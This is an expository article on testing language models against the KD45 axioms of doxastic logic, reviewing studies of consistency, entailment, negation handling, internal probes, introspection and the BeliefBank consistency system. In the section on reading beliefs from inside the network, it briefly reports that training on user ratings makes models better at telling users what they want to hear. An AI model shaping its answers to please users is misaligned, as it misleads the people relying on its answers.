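# Testing whether language models have beliefs with the consistency axioms of doxastic logic

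## The axioms of belief and how they become tests

Doxastic logic, named after the Greek *doxa* ("opinion"), is the branch of formal logic that studies which of an ideal reasoner's beliefs exclude each other and which require further beliefs. It developed alongside epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces the modern treatment of both to G.H. von Wright's work of 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Economists and computer scientists later also took up these logics.

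The axioms can also be used to test language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. A model trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next will readily state that vipers are vertebrates, but whether it believes this is disputed. A researcher can still check whether the model's answers fit together the way beliefs should without first settling the dispute. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) count some degree of logical consistency and sensitivity to new information among the marks of a system that has beliefs. They set no strict standard, because a strict one would also exclude much of what people sincerely say they believe.

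### The four axioms

Logicians write Bp for "the agent believes that p", where p is any statement. They also write ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if ..., then ...". A widely used system for belief, KD45, is named after its four axioms, K, D, 4 and 5.

Axiom D, the consistency axiom, is Bp → ¬B¬p. If an agent believes p, it does not believe not-p. For example, someone who believes the post office is open does not also believe it is not open.

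Axiom K is the closure axiom: B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq). If the agent believes that p implies q, and believes p, then it believes q. For example, someone who believes that today is Sunday, and that no post will come if it is Sunday, also believes that no post will come.

Axioms 4 and 5 concern the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs. Under axiom 4, positive introspection (Bp → BBp), an agent that believes p also believes that it believes p. The person who expects no post today would agree that she expects none if she thought about it. Under axiom 5, negative introspection (¬Bp → B¬Bp), an agent that does not believe p believes that it does not. If she has no idea whether her neighbour owns a dog, she believes that she does not believe he owns one.

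According to *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, the argument for axioms 4 and 5 is that an agent has direct access to its own beliefs but not the same access to whether they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that Hintikka endorsed axiom 4 for belief, while Wolfgang Lenzen raised objections. It calls negative introspection (axiom 5) "quite controversial", since the agent would need a complete overview of its own information.

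Axiom D also has a second common form. Van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics*, write it as ¬B(p ∧ ¬p), meaning that the agent never believes a contradiction. The two forms are equivalent for an agent that obeys K, because it would combine a belief in p and a belief in ¬p into a belief in p ∧ ¬p. An agent that breaks K can satisfy the second form while violating the first. For example, a language model might reject the obvious contradiction "A swallow is a bird and is not a bird" but still affirm each half when asked about them separately. A test of D therefore has to ask about each half separately.

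### What the axioms leave out

The KD45 axioms do not require beliefs to be true. The formula Bp → p holds if B stands for knowledge, since nobody can know something false, but it fails for belief. Hintikka treated this failure as the defining difference between knowledge and belief. An agent that believes that whales are fish and that fish have gills, and concludes that whales have gills, still satisfies K. A researcher can therefore check the axioms without knowing which statements are true, but a perfect score does not show that the beliefs are accurate.

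Negation completeness, the rule that for every p the agent believes either p or not-p, is not an axiom either. Under the standard definition of B, the agent believes p when p is true in every situation it regards as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the parallel definition for knowledge with Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The hen there clucks constantly, and a dog, if there were one, would never bark. Every situation Zoe regards as possible contains a hen, so she believes there is a hen. Some of these situations contain a dog and others do not, so she believes neither that there is a dog nor that there is none. Suspending judgment in this way violates no axiom of KD45.

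Closure is the axiom that no real agent can satisfy, although it seems reasonable for a single inference. The standard logics also contain a rule under which the agent believes every theorem of the logic. Suppose that q follows from p by a very long proof. Then p → q is a theorem, so the agent believes it, and by closure an agent that believes p also believes q. The agent therefore believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Someone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory would already believe all its theorems, including those that nobody has yet proved.

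Finite agents run out of time and memory long before that. Hintikka noted in 1962 that someone who knows p can easily overlook that q follows from it, especially when the two statements are complex. Awareness logic, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in 1987, addresses this by separating an agent's implicit beliefs, which include all the consequences, from its explicit ones, which include only those it is aware of. A simpler precaution when testing a real system is to keep the inferences short. It is fairer to expect a system to draw a consequence one step away, since every thinker misses consequences twenty steps away and researchers learn little from such a miss.

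### From axiom to test

To turn an axiom into a test, a researcher chooses sentences, a readout, and a threshold for "believes", then counts violations, and each choice affects the result.

The sentences in a test must have a known logical relation. Hase and colleagues used pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". This pair leaves out the premise that vertebrates have brains. A model that affirms the first sentence and denies the second violates K only if it also believes that premise. Otherwise, it just doesn't know that vertebrates have brains. A strict test of K therefore needs to include the premise as a third sentence.

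The readout is the procedure that measures the belief. An economist can measure a person's beliefs by offering a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. The choice shows which one the person thinks is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this does not work for a language model, which cannot receive the payment and may not care about it. Researchers instead use a yes-or-no answer, a probability that the model states in words, the probability it gives to the word "yes" as its next output, or a measurement inside the network.

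Every readout except the yes-or-no answer produces a number, so the researcher must decide how high a number counts as belief. The raw probability that a model gives to a sentence is a poor guide, because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) therefore proposes that a model believes p when its confidence in p is high relative to its confidence in the alternatives to p.

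The following table pairs each axiom with a result that would violate it.

| Axiom | Formula | Measurement that would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| D (consistency) | Bp → ¬B¬p | The model affirms "A swallow is a bird" and also affirms "It is false that a swallow is a bird" |
| K (closure) | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | The model affirms "A swallow is a bird" and "If a swallow is a bird, it has wings", but does not affirm "A swallow has wings" |
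| 4 (positive introspection) | Bp → BBp | The readout shows belief in "A swallow is a bird", but the model does not affirm "I believe that a swallow is a bird" |
| 5 (negative introspection) | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | The readout shows no belief in "There is a dog in the yard", but the model does not affirm "I do not believe that there is a dog in the yard" |

D creates negative obligations, where one answer excludes another, while K creates positive obligations, where one answer commits the model to giving another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of obligation. For example, a model that has produced a deduction has a positive obligation to answer yes when someone asks whether that deduction is correct.

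A researcher should not read a score on either axiom alone. A model that says yes to everything never violates K, because it affirms every conclusion, but it violates D on every pair of a statement and its negation. A model that affirms nothing satisfies both axioms, because it has no beliefs that could contradict each other and no premises that would commit it to a conclusion. Researchers can avoid giving such a model a perfect score on K by counting violations only over the cases where a model affirms both premises.

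A further difficulty is that "no" can mean either that the model believes not-p or only that it does not believe p. Suppose a model answers no to both "Is there a dog in the yard?" and "Is it false that there is a dog in the yard?" If "no" means absence of belief, the model is in Zoe's position and has not violated D, but if "no" means belief in the opposite, the model has contradicted itself. A test that accepts only yes or no, and treats "no" as belief in the opposite, implicitly adds negation completeness to the axioms.

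### Three sentences about a swallow

Suppose a model answers yes to "A swallow is a bird" and "Birds have wings", but no to "A swallow has wings". If the second sentence is read as covering swallows, the model has affirmed both premises and rejected the conclusion, which counts as one violation of K. The violation doesn't show which answer is wrong, because the model could restore consistency by accepting the conclusion or by rejecting a premise, such as "A swallow is a bird".

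Now suppose that the model states credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. It gives 0.96 to "A swallow is a bird", 0.93 to "Birds have wings", 0.62 to "A swallow has wings" and 0.55 to "It is false that a swallow has wings". Whether the model passes each test now depends on the threshold above which a credence counts as a belief.

| Threshold for belief | What the model believes | K | D |
|---|---|---|---|
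| 0.8 | Both premises | Violated | Satisfied |
| 0.6 | Both premises and the conclusion | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 0.5 | Both premises, the conclusion and its negation | Satisfied | Violated |

The same four numbers give three different results depending on the threshold, so a violation rate means little unless the researcher states the threshold. A threshold can even produce a violation when the agent's credences obey the laws of probability. If p and p → q each have a credence of 0.9, those laws allow a credence in q as low as 0.8. With a threshold of 0.85, an agent whose credence in q is 0.8 believes both premises but not the conclusion.

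### Credences and the right negation

A test can avoid the threshold by using the credences directly. Probability theory requires that Pr(p) + Pr(¬p) = 1, where Pr(p) is the agent's credence in p. The swallow model's credences of 0.62 and 0.55 add up to 1.17, which is 0.17 too high.

The sum rule is stricter than D. With a threshold above 0.5, credences that add up to 1 can never both count as beliefs, so an agent that obeys the sum rule obeys D as well. The reverse does not hold. An agent with credences of 0.2 in p and 0.3 in not-p believes neither at that threshold and satisfies D, yet its credences fall short of 1 by half. The sum rule still leaves room for an agent with no opinion, which can put 0.5 on each side, so it is not negation completeness in another form. (Probability theory has further rules, for conjunctions and for related questions, which tests of credences also use.)

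Both D and the sum rule depend on having the right negation, which can be hard to form in ordinary English. Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true. They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. The contradictory of "All swans are white" is "Not all swans are white". "All swans are not white", if it means that no swan is white, is only a contrary. Some swans are white and some are black, so both universal claims are false, and a well-informed model might give each a credence of 0.01. A researcher who mistook the pair for contradictories would expect the credences to sum to 1 and wrongly record an error of 0.98.

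This pair causes less trouble for D, since nobody who believes that there are swans should believe both claims. But if the test scores "no" as belief in the opposite, a model that rightly says no to both sentences appears to violate D. Many English speakers also use "All swans are not white" to mean "Not all swans are white", as in the proverb "All that glitters is not gold". It is therefore risky to build a test by inserting "not" into sentences by a mechanical rule. The form used in the swallow example, "It is false that ...", is clumsy but safer.

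### Reading a belief from inside the network

So far every readout has come from a model's output. But developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that this training makes a model better at telling users what they want to hear. That is one reason to look at what the network computes before it answers.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model processes these lists in a series of stages called layers. Each layer carries information from earlier tokens to later ones and recomputes the numbers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model uses the last token's activation at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana"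 a low one.

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes these activations as input. Researchers usually run many true and false sentences through the model, record the activation for each, and train the probe to tell true from false using only the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan whether a person takes a claim to be true. The probe's output, often a number between 0 and 1, can then serve as the readout. Researchers can run p and not-p through the model and check whether the probe's two outputs add up to 1.

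A probe that separates true from false sentences may be detecting another property that happens to go along with truth in the sentences the researchers chose. Partly for this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein require more than accuracy before they count a representation inside a model as belief-like. The representation must also be coherent (as the axioms require), be uniform across subjects, and play a role in producing the model's output.

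### Introspection, the neglected pair

Nearly all experiments on language models test D and K, and few test 4 or 5. One obstacle is that a test of axiom 4 needs two readouts, one for whether the model believes p and one for whether it believes that it believes p. The obvious way to get the second is to ask the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such answers are hard to trust because the training text includes people describing their own thoughts, so a model can produce a plausible self-report even if no internal state supports it.

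That study worked around the problem by planting a known representation in a model's activations and checking whether its self-reports changed to match. They sometimes did, most reliably in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models from 2025, but usually they did not. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) comes closer to the form of axiom 4. It compared models' stated judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey also reports a more favourable result from Binder and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour. It did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. None of these studies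 directly tests whether a model that believes p also believes that it believes p.

A related line of work starts from a puzzle that G.E. Moore described in 1942. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. In KD45, nobody can consistently believe it either. If an agent believes p ∧ ¬Bp, then by K it believes each half, so Bp and B¬Bp both hold. By axiom 4, Bp gives BBp. The agent therefore believes that it believes p and also believes that it does not believe p, which violates D.

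In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first test of this puzzle on language models. They built sentences from 200 propositions, told 12 models that a speaker named Robin had sincerely uttered them, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Nearly all the models ranked the sentences as people do, with Moore's sentences below ordinary ones and above contradictions. The models' answers also depended on whether Robin was asserting anything. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, models that reasoned before answering showed an average rise of 53 percentage points in acceptance of Moore's sentences, compared with 6 points for ordinary sentences.

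The models seem to have made these judgments without working out what Robin believes. Zheng and colleagues asked them what a speaker would say in a given state of mind and, separately, what state of mind lay behind a given sentence, and the two sets of answers did not match. Some models, the Qwen family and Claude Haiku 5.5 among them, mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests that they recalled the paradox and applied a rule about it. The questions are also all about Robin's beliefs, so a model could answer every one correctly and still violate axiom 4 in its own case.

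## Checking a model's answers for negation and entailment

The most direct way to test a language model against axioms D and K is to ask it separate questions and compare the answers. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works for commercial models that outsiders can only query.

Hase and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2021. They defended the word "belief" partly with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that even a thermostat has beliefs. On this view a belief is just a state that carries information, and it need not come with desires or goals. The peer-reviewed version, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023), reports the same measurements but omits the thermostat example. It uses "belief" rather than "knowledge" because knowledge, on the traditional account, has to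 be true and justified, and much of what a model has stored may be neither. A thermostat has too few states for consistency to matter much. To justify testing for consistency, the 2023 version cites criteria that Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak proposed for deciding when an animal has beliefs.

### The viper test

The test items came from Leap-of-Thought, a dataset that Alon Talmor and colleagues published in 2020. One item, with its unstated rule written out, is:

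- Premise: A viper is a vertebrate.
- Rule: A vertebrate has a brain.
- Conclusion: A viper has a brain.

Hase and colleagues had the model, RoBERTa-base, label the premise and the conclusion true or false separately, without asking it about the rule. RoBERTa-base has roughly 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. It doesn't write answers as a chatbot does, so they first trained it on 60% of the 14,939 items to classify sentences as true or false. They tested it on another 30% and averaged the results over five training runs.

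The answers were scored in two ways. The entailment test takes the items where the model accepts the premise and checks whether it also gets the conclusion right. The contrapositive test takes the items where the model gets the conclusion wrong and checks whether it also rejects the premise. For example, if vertebrates have brains and vipers do not, then vipers are not vertebrates.

| "A viper is a vertebrate" | "A viper has a brain" | Entailment test | Contrapositive test |
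|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Pass | Does not apply |
| True | False | Violation | Violation |
| False | False | Does not apply | Pass |
| False | True | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The last row breaks no rule, because an animal can have a brain without being a vertebrate, as an octopus does.

The model passed the entailment test 85.6% of the time and the contrapositive test only 16.5% of the time. Hase and colleagues concluded that models of this size show limited evidence of consistent beliefs. Both tests treat the same case as a violation, in which the model accepts the premise but gets the conclusion wrong. They differ only in what they count as a pass, and this difference explains much of the gap between the two scores.

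If the model accepts the premise on 1,000 items, it gets about 856 of the conclusions right and 144 wrong. A contrapositive score of 16.5% then implies only about 28 further items where the model rejected the premise and also got the conclusion wrong. It had little reason to reject premises, since the ones in this dataset are true. A model that accepted every true premise and got a single conclusion wrong would score 0% on the contrapositive test. Hase and colleagues also observed that their model predicted "true" too often, which lowers the score further. The 14.4% of accepted premises for which the model got the conclusion wrong is therefore more informative, though some of those errors may occur because the model never learned the rule.

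A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. On zsRE, a set of questions about facts in Wikipedia, a model of similar size gave the same answer to two phrasings of a question 69.5% of the time. The rate was 91.8% when the model's original answer was right and 61.4% when it was wrong, so a consistency score partly measures accuracy.

### Changing one answer and checking the others

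A model could pass the viper test without making any inference, because it may have learned from its training text that vipers are vertebrates and, separately, that they have brains. To find out whether one answer depends on another, Hase and colleagues adjusted a model's parameters until it gave a different answer to one question, and then asked the other questions again.

On Leap-of-Thought items whose premise the model had wrongly rejected, the model got 58.3% of the conclusions right before any edit. After an edit that corrected only the premise, it got 75.5% right with an editing method the researchers had trained for the purpose and 72.5% with ordinary gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks. The model therefore does not seem to store the premise and the conclusion as wholly separate facts.

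But a rise like this means little if an edit also changes answers that should stay the same. Hase and colleagues therefore used Wikidata5m, a large database of facts, to build a control from pairs of logically unrelated questions about the same person or thing. A pair might cover which award Mary Good received and where she studied. Her awards do not determine where she studied, so a model that changes its answer to the first question should keep its answer to the second.

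The models often failed this control. With the best editing method, they kept the unrelated answer about the same subject only 47.9% of the time, compared with 63.5% for their answers in general. After ten edits in a row, these figures fell to 7.4% and 27.8%. Editing the fact about the award disrupted the models' other answers about Mary Good more than their answers about other people, even though neither set of answers followed from the edited fact.

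This result partly reflects the editing methods, since a crude edit can damage a network whose answers were well organised before. The control still weakens the finding about vipers. On Leap-of-Thought, an edit changed only about 5% of the model's other answers, far less than the 17-point rise in correct conclusions, but Hase and colleagues had no unrelated pairs for that dataset. An edit to "A viper is a vertebrate" may disturb everything the model outputs about vipers, including answers unrelated to vertebrates.

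They also mapped these side effects on a larger scale. For each of 10,444 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, they reversed the model's answer and recorded which of its other answers changed. They could see no clear reason why only some claims were connected. If changing answer A changes B, and changing B changes C, then changing A ought to change C, at least on these datasets, but this held 66.6% of the time for FEVER and 24.4% for Leap-of-Thought.

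### Asking about all three sentences

The viper test doesn't show whether the model accepts the rule. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* by asking about every sentence in the inference. They asked each model three separate questions, for example whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. An item counted towards the coherence score only if the model answered yes to the first two, and it passed if the model also answered yes to the third, which makes this a strict test of K.

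They also discarded 593 of the 1,289 items in the dataset's test set (46%) as flawed. Some items had the wrong label. For example, the dataset marked "A flower is a plant" as never true. Others had no definite answer, such as "A plant is not a tall plant", which is true of some plants but not others. Hase and colleagues had also noted noise in their version of the data, so some of the violations in the viper test may be due to errors in the items.

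The following table gives the results for a selection of the models. Accuracy is the share of correct answers over all three sentences.

| Model | Accuracy | Coherence | Contrapositive coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 91.1% | 88.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude 2.0 | 71.0% | 72.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6% | 84.0% | 87.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.8% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
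| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.7% | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4 | 89.9% | 84.7% | 87.3% |

None of these models is still current. Among them, larger models were only somewhat more coherent, and Claude Instant 1.2, a small model, did best. Additional training to follow instructions made little difference in the Mistral family.

The contrapositive scores here, compared with the 16.5% from 2021, don't show that models have learned to reason backwards, because the newer models could earn most of their passes just by answering correctly. Ward and colleagues counted the items where the model accepted a premise such as "a blackbird is a bird" but denied the conclusion, and checked whether it also denied the general statement. Many general statements in the dataset are false, such as "a bird is a woody plant". A model that correctly denies this, and correctly denies that a blackbird is a woody plant,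 passes. In the viper test, a model had to reject a true premise to pass.

The same problem affects the main score. Coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 across the models (1 would be a perfect correlation), and coherence was lower than accuracy in 13 of the 14 models. If accepting both premises led a model to the conclusion, we would expect it to get the conclusion right more often than it gets sentences right in general. The comparison is rough because accuracy also includes the linking sentences, which may be easier. But the scores provide no evidence that the models worked out the conclusions from the premises, and they are equally consistent with the models looking up each sentence separately.

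Ward and colleagues define belief by behaviour, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's proposal that a model believes a statement if, when asked directly, it consistently outputs that statement or text consistent with it. They conclude that models can exhibit consistent beliefs on the sentences tested. However, they call question answering a narrow window into a model's beliefs and warn that the consistency they found may not carry over to other settings or other ways of measuring belief. Forcing a model to choose between yes and no also hides any doubt it might have expressed. Their conclusion is reasonable if belief is a pattern of answers, but it doesn't help someone who doubts that definition.

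### Questions with "not" in them

So far most of the sentences have been affirmative, and a model has denied them by answering "no" or "false". Models have had much more trouble with sentences that contain "not". *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2020), an early study of the problem, used cloze tests, in which a model fills in a missing word. A model that has learned about birds should complete "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." differently, but the models of the time tended to supply the same word in both cases.

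If we take its answers literally, a model that completes both sentences with "fly" has affirmed p and not-p, which violates D. But it seems odd to credit it with contradictory beliefs about birds. A simpler explanation is that the word "not" had almost no effect on its output.

Current models do react to "not", but unreliably. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They drew the questions from six existing benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and questions about images, and used four forms of negation: "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". A language model then checked each negated question for grammar, ambiguity and whether the negation applied to the whole question. This check removed 17% of the pairs, many because "never" had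 added a meaning about time, and left 105,048.

The researchers asked each model the original question and its negation separately. Among cases where the original answer was right, they counted how often the model gave the same answer to the negated question. Answering "Madrid" to both questions amounts to stating that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that it is not.

The eight models did this in 37% (Gemma 3 27B) to 71% (Llama 3.1 8B) of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, two commercial models released in 2026, did so in about 52% and 40% of cases. When a model did change its answer, the new one was almost always of the right kind, such as another city. The models of 2020 largely ignored "not". The word did affect these newer models, but often too little to change their answers.

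The results need some caution because the questions are peculiar. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, since almost anything would be a correct answer. A reader might take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid" to be helpful. A high rate of repetition therefore does not mean that the model would agree with the statement "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". The study measures how models answer open questions, and testing axiom D with yes-or-no questions could give quite different rates.

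The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the question was negated. This suggests that the errors come from how the model handles negation. If the model were undecided between two beliefs, one would expect it to contradict itself mostly where it was unsure.

### How a model processes "not"

Yoon and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in four open models, concentrating on Gemma 3 12B. They traced the influence of "not" through the network with activation patching, which means running a model on both versions of a question, copying part of the computation from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes. The influence reached the words that specify the kind of answer wanted ("the capital of") in the early layers, then passed from those words to the last token of the question, where the model forms its answer,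 in the middle layers. The direct route from "not" to the last token had little effect.

Adding "not" to a question shifted the activation at the last token in much the same direction whatever the question was about. The average similarity between the individual shifts and their mean reached 0.853, where 1 means identical directions. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it from the activation for a negated question, the model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The direction therefore helps cause the new answer.

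The signal has three effects on later layers. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, bring in less of the information from "Spain" that supports "Madrid". Other heads strengthen the general category, here cities. Some neurons then favour particular members of that category, such as Paris.

These favourites depend little on the answer that the model has to avoid, so the favourite is sometimes the very answer that the question rules out. If a model's favourite city is Paris, the model will do well on "What is not the capital of Spain?" and badly on the same question about France. Yoon and colleagues also found this pattern in the answers, where models repeated the original answer much more often when it was also their most common answer to negated questions.

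In the failures, the mechanism was active but too weak. The clearest example is one attention head in Gemma 3 12B. When the model answered correctly, "not" reduced this head's attention to the tokens that identify the answer from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated itself, it fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. Doubling the effect of the relevant neurons changed the answer in about 41% of the failures.

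People seem to process negation differently. According to studies of human readers that Yoon and colleagues cite, a person first retrieves the original meaning and then uses it to work out what to exclude. Knowing that Madrid is the capital therefore makes the negated question easier for such a reader, whereas it makes the question harder for the models. In 2026, Zhejian Zhou and colleagues also found a mechanism that suppresses the negated concept, but they attribute failures mainly to a separate shortcut in the late layers that overrides this mechanism. On either account, the contradiction arises while the model processes the question, and we need not suppose that the model has stored the belief that Madrid is not the capital.

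Training can reduce the failures, but it can also produce a model that passes the test for the wrong reason, and the overall rate of changed answers can hide this. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on examples of negated questions with suitable answers. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on questions from the same benchmark, but within each category a single answer made up about 92% of the responses. When that answer was the one to avoid, the model did worse than before training. The researchers' method, which requires a larger correction where the model was more confident, reached a similar rate on the training benchmark and kept the answers varied. It also raised the share of changed answers on the five other benchmarks from 47% to 85%.

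### Telling the causes of a violation apart

A model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate but denies that it has a brain may not believe that vertebrates have brains, or it may hold both beliefs and have failed to combine them. If one of the sentences contains a "not", the model may also have misread it. Only a failure to combine the beliefs strictly violates K, but a simple count of clashing answers includes all three cases. The same ambiguity arises when systems such as BeliefBank repair inconsistent answers and must select which one to change.

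A misread "not" is the easiest cause to rule out, because a researcher can remove the word. The viper item contains no negation, so this cause cannot explain a violation there. When the test is about negation itself, the researcher can rephrase the sentence without "not", for example by asking whether vipers are brainless. If the model contradicts itself only when the sentence contains "not", it has probably misread the word. The link with confidence that Yoon and colleagues found is further evidence of misreading, and so is the same shift in the activations for every topic.

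Researchers can check whether a model is missing a rule by asking it about the rule directly. When Ward and colleagues did this, their models still denied between 11% and 27% of the conclusions after accepting both premises. A missing rule cannot explain these denials unless the model reads the rule as allowing exceptions, as most people do when they accept "Birds fly" while knowing that penguins do not. Beginning the rule with "every" avoids this problem.

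Some of the remaining violations are not failures to combine beliefs either. Ward and colleagues asked about each sentence in only one wording, and the 2021 paraphrase results show that a different wording can change an answer, at least in small models. If a model says yes to "A blackbird is a bird" but no to "Blackbirds are birds", it is doubtful that the model stably believes the premise. A better test would ask each question in several ways and keep only the items where the model accepts both premises every time.

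The researcher can then put the two premises into the prompt and ask for the conclusion again. A model that now answers correctly can make the inference but did not when the premises were only stored in its parameters. A model that still answers incorrectly either cannot make the inference or gives its earlier answer more weight than the prompt. Adding text to the prompt can itself shift a model's answers, so this step needs a comparison with irrelevant premises of the same length.

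None of this shows whether a correct conclusion came from the premises or from memory. To find out, a researcher has to change a premise and see whether the conclusion changes too, as Hase and colleagues did by editing the model. About a quarter of the conclusions in their experiment were still wrong after the edit, and the cause is unknown because they had not asked about the rules. A stronger design would combine their edits with Ward and colleagues' three questions and add unrelated questions about the same animal. If correcting "A viper is a vertebrate" changed the answer about brains but not the answer about venom, and did so only in models that accept the rule, that would be good evidence that those models connect the two beliefs in the way K requires.

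## BeliefBank and other systems that make answers consistent

The tests described so far count contradictions without changing the model's answers. Other researchers have built systems that change the answers until they are consistent with each other. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) describes an early one. The paper illustrates the problem with a real exchange in which a question-answering system stated that oxygen is colourless, then that it is blue, then that plants produce oxygen, and finally that the gas plants produce is green.

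BeliefBank adds a belief-consistency layer to a language model. This layer is a component outside the neural network that stores the model's answers and changes those that clash. The model itself stays fixed.

### Beliefs, rules and penalties

A belief in BeliefBank consists of a sentence, a label (T for true or F for false) and a weight between 0 and 1. The entry ("a poodle is a dog", T, 0.9) records that the model answered yes with a confidence of 0.9.

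A constraint is a rule that connects the labels of two sentences, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". Each constraint has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. The researchers write two rules to state that nothing is both a bird and a fish: "if X is a bird, then X is not a fish" and "if X is a fish, then X is not a bird".

The inconsistency score, τ (tau), is the number of violated constraints divided by the number of applicable ones. A constraint applies if the system believes its condition. The system violates the constraint if it believes the condition but not the conclusion. If 200 constraints apply and the system violates 50 of them, τ is 0.25 and consistency, defined as 1 − τ, is 75%. The score does not use the penalty weights, so all violations count equally.

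BeliefBank repairs the beliefs with a weighted MaxSAT solver. A satisfiability (SAT) solver looks for an assignment of true and false that makes every formula in a set true. If none exists, a weighted MaxSAT solver finds the assignment that minimizes the total weight of the unsatisfied formulas. Kassner and colleagues give the solver both the rules and the model's answers as formulas. Breaking a rule adds the rule's weight to the total, and overriding an answer adds the model's confidence in that answer.

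Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model answers yes to "a swallow is a bird" with confidence 0.9 and to "a swallow is a fish" with confidence 0.6. Each of the two mutual-exclusion rules has a weight of 1.0. The solver can mark each statement true or false, which gives it four options.

| Labels after repair | Cost of broken rules | Cost of overridden answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and fish | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
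| Bird, not fish | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fish, not bird | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The cheapest option is to drop "fish", so the bank now records that a swallow is not a fish. The two rules are logically equivalent, since each is the contrapositive of the other, and writing both simply doubles the penalty. If each had a weight of only 0.25, keeping both answers would cost 0.5 and the solver would leave the contradiction in place. The system therefore enforces consistency only as far as the weights make it worthwhile. (The real system also multiplies all the confidences by a tuned factor, which sets how much the model's answers count against the rules.)

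When the bank holds more sentences, the solver can keep an answer because other answers depend on it. The model in the experiments said that a pine is a plant and also that it is a vertebrate. Dropping "plant" would have clashed with several other stored answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver dropped "vertebrate".

### Earlier answers as reminders

The solver changes answers after the model has given them. BeliefBank also has a feedback mechanism, which adds three stored beliefs to the prompt with each new question to try to improve the model's initial answer. When the researchers asked whether swallows have gills, the model answered yes, but it answered no when the prompt first stated that swallows are not fish.

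The BeliefBank paper tests two ways of choosing the reminders. One picks stored beliefs about the same animal or plant at random. The other uses the rules to find the stored beliefs that would clash most with a yes or a no to the new question.

Kassner and colleagues could only speculate about why a model benefits from reading its own answers. The reminders may direct it to important facts or settle ambiguities. For example, a reminder that a swallow has wings indicates that the word means a bird and not a gulp. The reminders also pass on mistakes. After the model wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, a reminder of that answer made it deny that a poodle is a dog, which it had accepted without the reminder. The results therefore depend partly on the order of the questions.

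### The experiment and its answer key

The model was Macaw, a question-answering system built on T5-large, with about 770 million parameters. The researchers took general facts about 121 concepts from ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge, and removed the false ones by hand. The remaining facts and the mutual exclusions made up 2,612 constraints. The researchers tested the system on 12,525 sentences about 85 animals and plants, in ten equal batches.

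Most of the sentences were false, so a system could get a high percentage right by rejecting every one. The researchers therefore measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of true sentences that the system accepts with the share of accepted sentences that are true. The figures after the last batch were as follows.

| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
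| With random reminders about the same entity | 77.8 | 72.3% |
| With relevant reminders | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| With the solver and relevant reminders | 86.6 | 97.0% |

The solver had more beliefs to use as the bank filled up. Its F1 was 72.3 after the first batch and rose steadily with later batches, while Macaw's own F1 stayed flat. Random reminders raised F1 by 8.5 points but left consistency unchanged, so a system can become more accurate without becoming more consistent.

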